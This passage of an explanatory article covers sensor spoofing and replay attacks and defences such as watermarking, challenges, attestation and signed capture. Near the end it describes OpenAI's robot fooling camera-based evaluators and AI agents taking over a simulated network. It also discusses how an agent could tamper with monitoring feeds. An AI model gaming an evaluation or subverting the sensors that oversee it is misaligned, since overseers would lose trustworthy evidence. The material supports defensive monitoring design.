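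Critics also complained that Rober had used Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with Full Self-Driving on (Dnistran, 2025, *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*). An older Model Y failed to detect the wall on every run, and Paul had to brake. A newer Cybertruck stopped by itself every time.

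Both of Paul's cars used only cameras, so a car doesn't need lidar to detect a wall like this one. The Cybertruck had better cameras, a newer computer and newer software, and the test can't separate their effects. In Tangermann's *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall*, Paul says the Model Y detected the wall only when it was almost touching it and its shadow had fallen on the paint. Two videos with a few runs each can show that a failure is possible, but they can't give a reliable failure rate.

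The Autopian fairly pointed out that drivers generally don't need to worry about enormous paintings of roads, and thought Rober's tests in fog and heavy rain were more worthwhile. Ordinary driving also gives better evidence than painted roads about whether cars need range sensors. Lambert reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, blamed hard-to-see pets for the limits on the company's robotaxi service at night. A dark pet on a dark road isn't a depiction, but lidar can help with it for a related reason, which is that lidar's signal depends much less on how visible the animal is to a camera. Musk once called lidar a fool's errand, and Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) reports that the chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo still disagrees.

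### What a second detector adds

Suppose a face scanner has a colour detector and a depth detector. Each misses 5% of attacks and rejects 2% of honest users. If the scanner requires both to accept and their errors are independent, the share of attacks that get through is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25%. An honest user now has two chances of being turned away, so the share rejected is

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396

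or about 4%. Other rules give different balances, again with independent errors.

| Rule for accepting someone | Attacks accepted | Honest users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, used alone | 5% | 2% |
| Both of two detectors accept | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| Either of two detectors accepts | 9.75% | 0.04% |
| At least two of three detectors accept | 0.7% | 0.12% |

The majority rule improves both rates but requires a third detector. A system can combine the detectors' scores instead of counting votes, as NIST has tried with face spoof detectors.

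Independence is a strong assumption. If two detectors each miss a share p of attacks, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two detectors each miss 5% of spoofs, a correlation of only 0.1 between their misses raises the combined miss rate from 0.25% to about 0.7%. With a correlation of 1, the combined rate is 5%, so the second detector adds nothing.

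The correlation depends on which attacks each detector misses. Imagine 100 attacks, five of them with masks that have both the look and the shape of a face. If both detectors miss those five and catch everything else, each has a 5% miss rate and so does the pair. If instead the colour detector misses five good prints and the depth detector misses the five masks, each still misses 5%, but together they miss nothing, which is better than if their errors were independent. A buyer who sees only the two average error rates can't tell these cases apart, so the tester has to report how the combined system does against each attack species.

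Depth estimates from one image and from two partly complement each other, since pictures and screens mislead single-image estimates more, while glass and mirrors mislead two-image estimates more. A system that could identify the kind of surface in front of it could use the more reliable estimate.

### When the sensors disagree

A fixed voting rule can't handle both the phantom and the painted wall. In a car with a camera and lidar, only the camera indicates an obstacle when the pedestrian is a projection, and only the lidar indicates one at the painted wall. If the car brakes when either sensor indicates an obstacle, it will stop for the wall but also for the phantom. If it brakes only when both sensors indicate one, it will ignore the phantom but hit the wall. Always trusting the lidar works in both cases but fails when the lidar misses an obstacle.

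When a camera and a lidar disagree, it helps to ask what would produce both signals. If the camera records a pedestrian and the lidar measures smooth road in the same place, a picture on the road would explain both. If the camera records open road and the lidar measures a flat upright surface, the surface may be a wall with a road painted on it. But if the lidar returns nothing where the camera records a person, a picture is a poor explanation, since the road under it should have reflected some light. The lidar may have failed, or the person may be wearing something very dark, so the car should treat the person as real.

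Yao and colleagues built a learned version of this for depth estimates. Their system gives a vision-language model the colour image and two depth estimates, one made from a single image and the other from a pair. The model's output helps produce a map of how far to trust the two-camera estimate in each region. The approach depends on the model recognising mirrors, and the prompts direct its attention to reflective and transparent materials.

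Agreement between sensors does not prove that an object is real, because attackers can spoof range sensors too. According to Ben-Gurion University, a Chinese team deceived a Tesla's sensors with radio, sound and light equipment as early as 2016.

When no single explanation fits, the system can take another measurement, and what it does in the meantime should depend on which mistake would be worse. A car can slow down, which gives its sensors more time and causes only a short delay if the road is clear. A phone can ask for a PIN, and it should also do this when its depth sensor returns no data, because accepting the colour image alone would leave it as easy to spoof as a phone without a depth sensor.

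## Making the scene respond: challenges and physical watermarks

When a signal is in doubt, a system can change something in the scene, rather than only measure again, and check whether the signal changes to match. This is called active detection. It works against recordings because the change is fresh, meaning that whoever made the recording did not know what the change would be.

Suppose a phone asks its user to turn their head ten times and picks left or right at random each time. A fixed recording has a one-half chance of matching each request. With k independent requests of this kind, the chance that it matches all of them is

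2^−k

which is 1 in 1,024 for ten requests. Repeated tries add up here too. Someone with 1,000 tries would have about a 62% chance of getting through at least once.

The formula assumes that the attacker has one fixed recording. *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras* (Valente and Cárdenas, 2015) points out that a light switching on and off in a camera's view is a weak challenge, because an attacker needs only one saved frame with the light on and one with it off. More rounds would not help. The challenge needs more possible answers than anyone could have recorded. Valente and Cárdenas used strings of 50 or more random letters and digits. With 62 characters to choose from, there are more than 10^89 strings of length 50.

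Honest users also make mistakes, and more requests give them more chances to do so. The table assumes ten left-or-right requests and an honest user who has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong.

| Rule for passing | Fixed recording passes | Honest user rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All ten correct | 0.1% | 18% |
| At least nine correct | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| At least eight correct | 5.5% | 0.1% |

### Movements, light and gaze

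Some face checks require the user to turn their head, blink or make a gesture. Others flash a random series of colours on the phone's screen, and software checks that the light reflected from the face changes to match. With four colours and five flashes there are 4^5 = 1,024 possible series, as many as there are for ten requests to turn left or right.

*A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) combines a random gaze challenge with random changes in brightness. The system calculates how closely the eyes' responses correlate with each. In a replayed video, the eyes respond to an earlier challenge, so both correlations fall towards zero.

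These checks take time and exclude some people. Ten head movements at two seconds each take 20 seconds, though coloured flashes can be much quicker. Someone with a stiff neck may be unable to turn their head, a blind person can't follow a target on a screen, and flashing light can be dangerous for people with photosensitive epilepsy. The operator can offer these users a different check, but it has to be about as hard to fool, since an attacker may be able to choose it too.

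A bigger problem is software that produces the right response on the spot. In a real-time face swap, a live person receives the request and moves as asked, while software replaces their face with someone else's in every frame. The 2^−k formula no longer applies because nobody fixed the response in advance. Software can now make convincing deepfakes in real time, according to Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) cites a widely reported case in which someone authorised a transfer of 25 million US dollars after a video call with a deepfake of a chief financial officer.

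A challenge can still make the software's task harder, since an unusual pose or a partly covered face may expose errors. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* measured how much this helps, using 108 live sessions, both genuine and fraudulent, with six people, 24 impersonated identities and two face-swap programs. In some cases, adding random gestures to passive detectors gave little or no benefit.

They also tried to detect attacks from the delay before the response appeared, because synthesis takes time. Timing alone gave an AUROC of 0.732, which means a random attack looked more suspicious than a random genuine session about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The measured delay also included the user's reaction time and the delay of the virtual camera, the program that fed the false video into the system, so it does not measure synthesis time alone.

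The dual-stream eye check penalises unusual delay in proportion to its square, so an extra 200 milliseconds adds four times the penalty of an extra 100. This works as long as synthesis is noticeably slower than a person's response. Faster computers will shorten the synthesis delay, and a very short delay would be hard to distinguish from that of a slightly slow user.

Kohler and colleagues look for deepfakes in video calls without making explicit requests. The person checking knows what is on the other person's screen, so software can estimate which part of the screen the other person is looking at. People's gaze in conversation follows patterns, which Kohler and colleagues argue deepfakes cannot mimic. This would spare honest users any extra task, but the argument may not hold for later deepfakes.

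### The replayed readings at Natanz

Operators of a large industrial plant mostly watch numbers on a screen, so a recording of normal sensor readings can deceive them much as a replayed video deceives a face scanner. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware built to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. One of its two attack routines raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reports that this routine first recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. Both the operators and the automatic alarms received the old values.

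Many accounts attribute this trick to Stuxnet's other routine, which changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about the malware. The speed routine simply suspended the normal control program, so the stored readings stopped updating. Because rotor speed is constant in normal operation, the frozen readings would have looked right.

Langner adds that staff in the hall might have heard the attack. Anyone who had taken off their ear protection would have heard a group of 164 centrifuges slow from 63,000 revolutions per minute almost to a stop, then speed up again. The sound came straight from the machines without passing through the infected controller.

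### Adding a secret signal to the controls

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way for a control system to detect replayed readings. It adds a small random signal, the physical watermark, to its own commands and checks that the sensors respond to it. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, survey this work and describe the plant with two equations:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

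y(k) = C x(k) + v(k)

Here x(k) is the state of the plant at step k (such as its pressures and temperatures), u(k) is the control input, and y(k) is the set of sensor readings. The terms w and v are random disturbances, and the matrices A, B and C describe how the plant behaves.

A standard procedure called a Kalman filter combines the model with past readings to produce x̂(k), a prediction of the state before the next reading arrives. The difference between the reading and its predicted value is the residual:

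r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

The detector adds up the squared residuals over the last T steps, after scaling them by their normal variability P:

g(k) = sum of r(i)ᵀ P⁻¹ r(i) over the last T steps

With m sensors and no attack, g follows a chi-squared distribution (the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables) with mT degrees of freedom, so its average is mT. The operator sets a threshold and raises an alarm when g exceeds it. For example, with one sensor and ten steps, the average is 10, and a threshold of 18.3 gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

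A replay often passes this test because the recorded readings came from the same plant in normal operation and have the same statistics as real ones. Whether it passes depends on the matrix

𝒜 = (A + BL)(I − KC)

where L describes how the controller reacts to the estimated state, K describes how strongly the filter corrects itself after each reading, and I is the identity matrix. If repeated multiplication by 𝒜 makes differences grow, the predictions and the recording drift apart, and detection eventually becomes certain without a watermark. If it makes them shrink, the filter settles into agreement with the recording and the alarm rate falls to its ordinary false alarm rate. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, likewise show that passive detection can fail against an attacker who knows the system's model and has access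 to some of its inputs and outputs.

Without a watermark, the controller would use the input u*(k) that minimises its long-run cost. With one, it uses

u(k) = u*(k) + Δu(k)

where Δu(k) is fresh random noise with mean zero and covariance Q. The controller knows the noise it has just added and includes the expected effect in its prediction. Real readings contain that effect, but replayed readings contain the effects of old noise instead.

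Liu and colleagues give the average of the statistic in both cases, with the replay value holding once the attack has run for a while:

normal operation: mT

replay: mT + 2T × tr(CᵀP⁻¹CU)

The matrix U measures the accumulated effect of the watermark and satisfies U = 𝒜U𝒜ᵀ + BQBᵀ. The symbol tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The factor of 2 arises because the residual has two extra parts, one from the new noise, which affects only the prediction, and one from the old noise, which affects only the recording.

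### What the watermark costs

The noise pushes the plant away from its best setting. Engineers measure the loss with the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) cost, the long-run average of

xᵀWx + uᵀVu

where W and V set how much deviations of the state and control effort matter. The watermark raises this average by

ΔJ = tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q]

where S is a matrix that comes from the design of the controller. Both the added cost and the rise in the detection statistic are proportional to Q, so doubling the variance of the noise doubles both. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, therefore describe better detection as something the operator obtains by conceding control performance.

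A tank with one pump and one level sensor gives a rough idea of the size of the trade-off. With A, B, C, both cost weights and the variances of both disturbances set to 1, the LQG cost without a watermark is about 2.24. A watermark of variance Q adds 2.62Q to this cost and raises the average statistic per reading from 1 to 1 + 0.78Q during a replay. The last column below gives the number of readings after which this rise equals three standard deviations of the statistic's normal variation.

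| Added control cost | Watermark variance Q | Average statistic per reading under replay | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.07 | about 4,050 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 1.33 | about 160 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 1.67 | about 40 |

So a small watermark can work, but slowly, at least with the chi-squared test. That test uses only the size of the residuals, although the controller also knows which noise it added. Liu and colleagues describe a better test that uses that noise. In the tank example, simply checking whether the residuals correlate with the missing noise would reduce the number of readings needed from 4,050 to about 270.

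Liu and colleagues also simulated a randomly generated plant with three sensors and two control inputs. They let the watermark raise the LQG cost by at most 10% of its best achievable value. The system had to learn its model from data, since engineers often don't have an exact one. They then recorded 100 readings and replayed them as the next 100. The detection statistic was clearly higher during the replay, and the system's estimate of it closely followed the value calculated with full knowledge of the plant. This was a single simulated run, and the system faced no attack while it was learning.

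Other designs reduce the loss of control performance. One applies the watermark only periodically. Another filters each sensor's output with secret settings that change over time, and the receiver reverses the filter, so the plant runs as before. A recording made under old settings will usually not decode properly under new ones. But this design adds nothing to the plant's inputs, so it can't detect when someone gives the sensor false conditions to measure. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the original kind of watermark to plants that linear equations describe poorly, and provides conditions that guarantee a given level of detection and limit the loss of performance.

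The basic scheme assumes an attacker who replays data without knowing how the plant works. Liu and colleagues cite later research that found the scheme fails against a more capable class of attacker. An attacker who could read the watermarked commands and had a good model of the plant could calculate the response the controller expects, much as someone using a face swap can turn left when asked.

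### A trial on a water network

Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tested a watermark on real equipment. (A CPS, or cyber-physical system, is one in which computers control a physical process.) Their test network modeled a city's water supply at small scale, with six tanks representing consumers. In earlier experiments on it, an attacker had diverted water while replaying normal readings, and the detector had failed to detect the attack.

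The researchers varied the opening of each tank's inlet valve at random between 25% and 45%. Below 25%, the meter could barely detect a change in flow, and above 45% the flow was already close to its maximum. They chose the range so that consumers would still get the water they needed on average.

Instead of a chi-squared test, Ahmed and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of two sets of residuals. Its statistic is

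D = the largest value of |F(x) − G(x)|

where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of each set that lie at or below x. Replayed readings without a watermark have a narrower spread than watermarked ones, so D is large. The share of replays detected depended on how many readings went into each decision.

| Readings per decision | Tanks 1 to 5 | Tank 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67–88% | 53% |
| 120 | 89–100% | 60% |
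| 250 | 100% | 71% |
| 500 | 100% | 81% |

The sixth tank shows that a watermark can work well in most of a plant but much less well in one part. Frequent valve movements also use energy and wear out components, and the method doesn't suit equipment that can only be fully on or off.

A more serious limitation is that the test checks only whether the readings have the spread of a watermarked signal, not whether they contain the current watermark. A recording that an attacker made while the watermark was running would have the same spread. Ahmed and colleagues leave this case to future work. The tests that Liu and colleagues describe avoid this weakness because they compare each reading with the noise that the controller has just added.

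### A fresh code in the camera's view

Valente and Cárdenas applied the same idea to security cameras. They placed a display in the camera's view. Every few seconds, a separate computer, the verifier, sent the display a new random string to show as plain text or a QR code, then looked for the string in the video. The camera needed no changes, and the scheme was designed to work even if an attacker had taken over the camera and its secret keys. Only the verifier had to be trustworthy, though checking stored footage later also required a secure record of past challenges.

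The software had to read the codes reliably from ordinary video. Valente and Cárdenas tested 100 challenges at each of six lengths, from 50 to 300 characters. The software tried several black-and-white versions of each frame and decoded 90% to 100% of the QR codes, depending on length. It read 89% to 93% of the characters correctly when the challenges were plain text.

They then replayed old footage. With QR codes the verifier raised an alarm at once, because it decoded a string that it had not just sent. With plain text, the share of correct characters fell from about 89% to under 4%. Valente and Cárdenas kept a running score for text:

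S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + ε(k) − δ)

Here ε(k) is the reading error for challenge k, and δ is an allowance for normal mistakes. The score stays low under normal errors but crosses the alarm threshold when a string is wrong. In the paper's tests, a single false frame was enough to trigger the alarm.

Plain text did better than QR codes against an attacker who knew the rules, even though QR codes were easier to read. A QR code either decodes or doesn't, and the verifier had to tolerate a few failures in a row to avoid false alarms. With a new code every three seconds, an attacker who showed unreadable codes could have stayed undetected for about nine seconds. More frequent codes and a stricter limit on failures would cut this to about two seconds. Text can be scored as partly correct, so the verifier could tell a slightly misread string from a missing one.

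Valente and Cárdenas chose the thresholds so that no false alarms occurred in their tests. But the tests used only hundreds of codes, and a camera that gets a new code every three seconds receives 28,800 a day. Changes in daylight or a person walking past the display could also make codes harder to read than they were in the laboratory.

### What a correct response establishes

A correct code shows only that some information left the room after the verifier chose the code, and the rest of the frame may be older. Valente and Cárdenas considered a forger who puts the correct code into an old picture, and in one example they exposed the forgery with a tool that finds areas with unusual compression errors. They call the contest between such tools and forgers a cat-and-mouse game, but forgers have little time if the next code is due within seconds.

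*Improving the security of visual challenges* (2019) again addresses adversaries who can capture the correct challenge and re-create it in a false video. It adds new challenges and considers infrared LEDs and coloured light bulbs as well as displays. A QR code occupies one small area, but a coloured bulb lights much of the room, so a forger would have to change the shadows and reflections on many surfaces.

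Live, unaltered video may still show a depiction. Suppose a camera watches a safe and a display beside it that shows the code, and someone puts a life-size photograph of the closed safe in front of the real one. The live video will show the right code even if the real safe is open. Filming a print or a screen with a real camera is called recapture. Coloured light might not reveal it either, because a photograph reflects coloured light too.

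Face checks have the same limitation. A person wearing a good mask can turn left when asked, and the mask will reflect the colours of the screen. A correct response is therefore only weak evidence against a mask, though it is good evidence against a replayed video.

The watermark equations include a similar condition. The replay statistic rises by 2T × tr(CᵀP⁻¹CU), which is zero if the noise never affects anything the sensors measure. If a plant has a valve in one pipe and a sensor in an unconnected pipe, varying the valve provides no evidence about that sensor. A sensor that responds correctly may still be inaccurate. If someone has shifted all its readings by the same amount, they will still rise and fall with the watermark, and a detector that looks only for that pattern will miss the shift.

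A challenge is useful if the real thing and the suspected depiction would respond to it differently. Moving a camera sideways can expose a flat print, and a fresh code can expose old footage. Neither would have prevented the false accusation in Ningbo on its own. The traffic camera was live, so a fresh code would not have helped. A second viewpoint might have shown that the face was flat, but the system would also have had to treat a flat face as a reason not to accuse anyone.

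A freshness check would not have caught OpenAI's grasping robot either. The robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators were watching genuine video of it doing so. A display beside the robot could have shown the correct code in every frame, and the illusion would have been the same.

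## Securing the path from sensor to judge

A spoof detector can protect a system only if the data it examines came from the sensor. Even if a bank's face check accepted every video of a live customer and rejected every video of a print, a screen or a mask, an attacker could still get in by injecting a recording of the customer's live face. The detector would correctly classify the video as showing a live person, although nobody was in front of the camera.

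Attackers can choose the weakest route, just as they can choose the most effective species of fake. If presentation attacks succeed 5% of the time and injection attacks 30%, stopping every presentation attack makes no difference to an attacker who can do either. ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* notes that many identity-verification vendors have reported a rise in injection, often through virtual cameras or emulators (programs that imitate a whole phone).

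### Checking which device sent the data

The receiving system can check whether the data look as if they came from the expected hardware, for instance whether the resolution and image noise fit the phone the user appears to have. This is a form of passive detection, so it works only while the imitation has flaws.

Device attestation relies instead on a secret, a private key that the manufacturer installed in a chip in the phone. The bank's server sends the phone a random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of the running software, then signs the fingerprint and the number together. The server checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software. An emulator fails this check because it has no such key, and an old answer fails because it contains the wrong number. But a correct answer shows only that approved software was running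 on a genuine device, and approved software can have flaws.

Laboratories have had a common method for testing injection defences only since late 2024. On 13 October of that year, the European standards body CEN provisionally approved a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, for an initial three years (*Biometric data injection attack detection*, 2024). Laboratories that follow it test how a product handles both injection attacks and honest use. The specification excludes presentation attacks, which the ISO/IEC standard covers, and the cryptography in secure chips. A product could therefore conform even if nobody had examined the chip that its attestation depends on.

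The international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is at an earlier stage. Committee members voted in December 2024 to take up the project with CEN's text as the starting point, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. ISO (2025) circulated a first working draft for comment in April 2025. In June 2026, the entry for ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* still listed it as a working draft.

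### How a camera signs a photograph

Attestation gives evidence about a device, while signed capture attaches evidence to the data, so that anyone who receives a photograph later can check it. The main open standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include camera makers, software companies and broadcasters.

1. The camera receives a private key and a certificate. The certificate contains the matching public key and a statement, signed by an issuing authority, about whose key it is. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* keeps the private key in the camera's chipset. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes prototypes with Canon cameras in which secure hardware prevents anyone from extracting or copying the key.
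2. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera computes a hash of the image, h = H(image). A hash is a short number that changes completely if even one pixel does.
3. The camera puts h into a record with details such as the time, and signs the record: s = Sign(private key, record). It stores the record and s in the image file.
4. Editing software that supports C2PA adds its own signed entry for each set of changes.
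5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks each signature with the public key, and checks that the certificate comes from an authority on a trusted list and that nobody has revoked it.

A valid signature proves that something with access to the private key signed exactly this data. It proves that a particular camera recorded these pixels only if the key has never left the camera and the camera signs only what its own sensor recorded.

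Even then, the signature is no evidence that the scene was real. If the traffic camera in Ningbo had signed its pictures, the picture of Dong Mingzhu's face on the bus would have had a valid signature. A signature also doesn't show that a picture is recent, because last year's photograph still has a valid signature today. Sony adds a time from its own server, since photographers can change the camera's clock.

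### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon brought signed capture to its Z6III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. To use it, photographers had to request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera. By 4 September Nikon had confirmed a fault and was suspending the service. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode let him get a valid signature for a picture taken with an uncertified camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got a valid signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

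The second condition failed because the camera signed pixels that had not come from its sensor. Nobody had to steal a key or break the cryptography.

Later that month, Nikon emailed its users that it was invalidating every certificate it had issued. In the email, quoted by PetaPixel, Nikon warned that the credentials on existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". The fault had existed since the service began, so no earlier certificate was safe, and honest photographers lost their proof along with Horshack.

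Revocation also works only if the viewer's software checks for it. Horshack found that the available verification tools did not check by default and still accepted his fakes, but rejected them once he turned the check on. heise online's *Photo news* compares these certificates to the ones behind the padlock in a web browser, which issuers can also revoke. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, since other people maintain the tools. The service was still disabled almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

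### Photographing a screen with a trustworthy camera

Even when signing works as intended, a forger can put a forgery in front of the camera. Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) studied this use of recapture in *Scoop*. They point out that people spreading a false picture used to have no need to rephotograph it, because they could publish the file. Signed capture gives them a reason to, since the rephotographed fake carries a genuine signature.

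The researchers first tested whether people notice. They showed 43 students 16 photographs each, half of them originals and half recaptured from large, high-quality televisions with the frame out of view. The students knew that some were recaptures, yet they classified only 50.15% correctly, where guessing would score 50%. They caught 44% of the recaptures and wrongly flagged about 44% of the originals. (The paper prints the second figure as 56.1%, but that contradicts the overall score and seems to be the share of originals the students got right.)

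Scoop, the researchers' detector, uses a phone's time-of-flight sensor, which measures distance with light and so can find a flat screen. But walls and floors are flat too, so Scoop also runs a neural network that estimates depth from the colour picture alone. Every such network the researchers tried mistakenly estimated depth in a scene on a television when the frame was out of view, much as a person would. Scoop highlights a region in red if the network estimates depth where the sensor measures a flat surface. It doesn't flag a bare wall, because both methods measure the wall as flat.

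The two depth maps never agree exactly, because the sensor's map is coarse and noisy, while the network's is detailed but often wrong about distances across a whole scene. Scoop splits the sensor's map into separate surfaces and compares each one with the same part of the network's map. It tries up to three ways of matching them and flags the surface only if all three fail. The depth map is part of the photograph's signed record. Editing software may delete parts of the map, for example when someone crops the picture, but may not add to it.

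For the evaluation, Liu and colleagues assembled 78 recaptures and 44 ordinary scenes, using televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard cutouts.

| Phone | Depth map for photos | Recaptures caught | Ordinary scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 768 × 432 | 94.8% | about 2.2% |
| iPhone 14 Pro, reduced | 320 × 180 | 90.9% | 17.8% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus | 310 × 205 | 74.0% | 17.8% |

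The paper gives the iPhone's false alarm rate as 0.02%. Its other percentages fit 77 recaptures and 45 ordinary scenes, and a rate of 0.02% is impossible with only 45 scenes. One false alarm in 45 is 0.022, or about 2%, so the paper probably printed a fraction as a percentage. The "95% accuracy" in the paper's summary is the share of recaptures detected. It corresponds to four misses in 77, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%.

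The results depended heavily on the sensor. The Samsung phone uses a different kind of time-of-flight sensor, which is more affected by light bouncing around a room, and the researchers had to align it with the colour camera themselves. On scenes that mixed several cutouts, or displays and real objects, the Samsung caught less than half the share that the iPhone did. Reducing the iPhone's depth resolution raised its false alarms from one scene to eight but cut the average analysis time from 69 seconds per photo to three.

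Scoop can't help when the forged subject is flat. A photograph of a doctored contract is flat by both methods, just like a photograph of a real one. Liu and colleagues also exclude displays with a lifelike three-dimensional shape. Their phones' sensors reached only about 8 metres. They meant Scoop to assist a viewer, not to give a verdict, which seems right because recaptures are probably rare. If one photograph in 1,000 were a misleading recapture, only about 4% of the iPhone's alarms would be correct.

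Sony already sells a check of this kind. Sony acknowledges that a signature alone can't distinguish a real subject from a picture on a high-definition monitor, so some of its cameras also record depth. They capture the image and the depth along a single light axis, which should avoid the alignment problem that Liu and colleagues had with the Samsung phone. Anyone with suitable software can check a C2PA signature, but only subscribers to Sony's service can check the depth. The service was originally for news organisations. *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (Pageau, 2026) reports its extension to photographers on 2 December 2026.

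Sony describes the depth check as highly accurate but gives no error rates alongside that description, so the check is hard to compare with Scoop. In the version for photographers, Sony adds that the service verifies how a photo was made, not whether a claim about its content is true. A photo of actors staging a robbery would pass the depth check, because the actors are real and three-dimensional.

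### Cameras inside other people's nuclear plants

Photojournalists want their cameras to produce good evidence, but an overseer's sensors may have to work on premises where someone doesn't want them to. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with this problem for decades, because it checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons and has to leave equipment in plants that those states control. According to one of its bulletins, the IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has over 23,000 seals in place.

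The agency's newer cameras protect the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys inside one sealed core. That leaves little room to inject anything between the sensor and the point where the camera authenticates its data. The design uses public-key cryptography, so someone who has only the public key can check the data but can't forge them. The agency can therefore share a camera with another inspectorate or with the state itself.

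Seals make tampering visible, but the IAEA's equipment handbook, written in about 2011, stresses that they provide no physical protection. The simplest is a metal cap with random scratches on the inside, which inspectors compare with a picture taken at installation. An electronic version sends a pulse of light through a loop of optical fibre about every 125 milliseconds and records each opening. If anyone opens the housing, the seal erases its keys and can no longer produce valid data.

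The handbook also has a rule for timing. A camera must record at least two images of any removal, so that inspectors can tell which way the object went. If the fastest possible removal takes time T, the interval between pictures can be at most

T / 2

For a removal that takes ten minutes, that means a picture at least every five.

Where inspectors can't easily reach the material, the agency often covers each credible route for removing it with two devices that work independently and aren't vulnerable to the same tampering method or fault. It might combine a seal with a camera, or use two different kinds of seal. This helps keep the correlation between the devices' failures low. The agency also has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorises.

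These measures did not replace site visits. The IAEA reports that about 275 inspectors regularly work on site and that they verified some 27,900 seals in 2021. The agency has also had to consider tampering in front of a genuine camera, possibly including depictions placed before the lens. Its handbook lists a laser range finder, then under development, to counter such tampering.

The system has limits. Seals and cameras complement the accounting of nuclear material, but *Containment and Surveillance* (Richter, 2008) says they "can only provide indications" of a possible diversion. One reason, according to an older IAEA bulletin, is that film of a cask being moved doesn't show how many fuel elements are inside. If the lights fail, the record is inconclusive. Cameras also cover only the places where the agency has installed them. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had built an undeclared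 nuclear programme alongside its declared one, and better cameras at the declared sites would not have revealed it.

The watched party may also control access to the equipment, and tamper-proof data are of little use if the inspector can't collect them. UN News' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021) reports that the agency's head travelled to Tehran in September 2021 and agreed with Iran on servicing the cameras there and fitting new memory cards.

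A company that runs AI agents is better placed in this respect, since it owns the building and can inspect its sensors whenever it likes. But a state's technicians have to reach a camera physically to interfere with it, while a software agent may be working on the network that carries the camera's data.

### An agent that can take over the network

Current models can break into well-defended networks, at least in simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than its earlier tests and no planted way in. On 1 December 2026, it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). As recently as April, the institute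 had reported the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the runs were independent, this implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% under those conditions. But the conditions were favourable, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security staff were watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also set the models the task of breaking in, so the result is evidence of their ability to do so but not of their inclination.

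A developer who relies on a camera or a log to oversee a capable agent can't assume that the software between the sensor and the judge is safe. Signing each frame at the sensor helps, because an intruder who controls the network but not the key can't alter a frame without invalidating its signature. The intruder could still delete frames, so the overseer has to treat a missing frame as a failed check, not as a sign that nothing happened.

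Signing gives no protection if the intruder gets into the computer that checks the signatures, since that computer could then report a pass for anything. Valente and Cárdenas's scheme for security cameras also depends on its verifier being secure. The camera's own software is another weak point, as Nikon's customers found. Zero Energy was a simulated company network, so the models' success there is only weak evidence that they could extract a key from a camera's security chip.

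## What independent tests have found

A company that sells spoof detectors can choose which results to publish, and it may have trained its products on the same public datasets that an outsider would use to check them. Two US government bodies have reduced both problems by running their own tests of many developers' detectors, using images the developers had not seen or live volunteers. Their tests covered attacks at the camera but not injection.

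### NIST's test of 82 detectors

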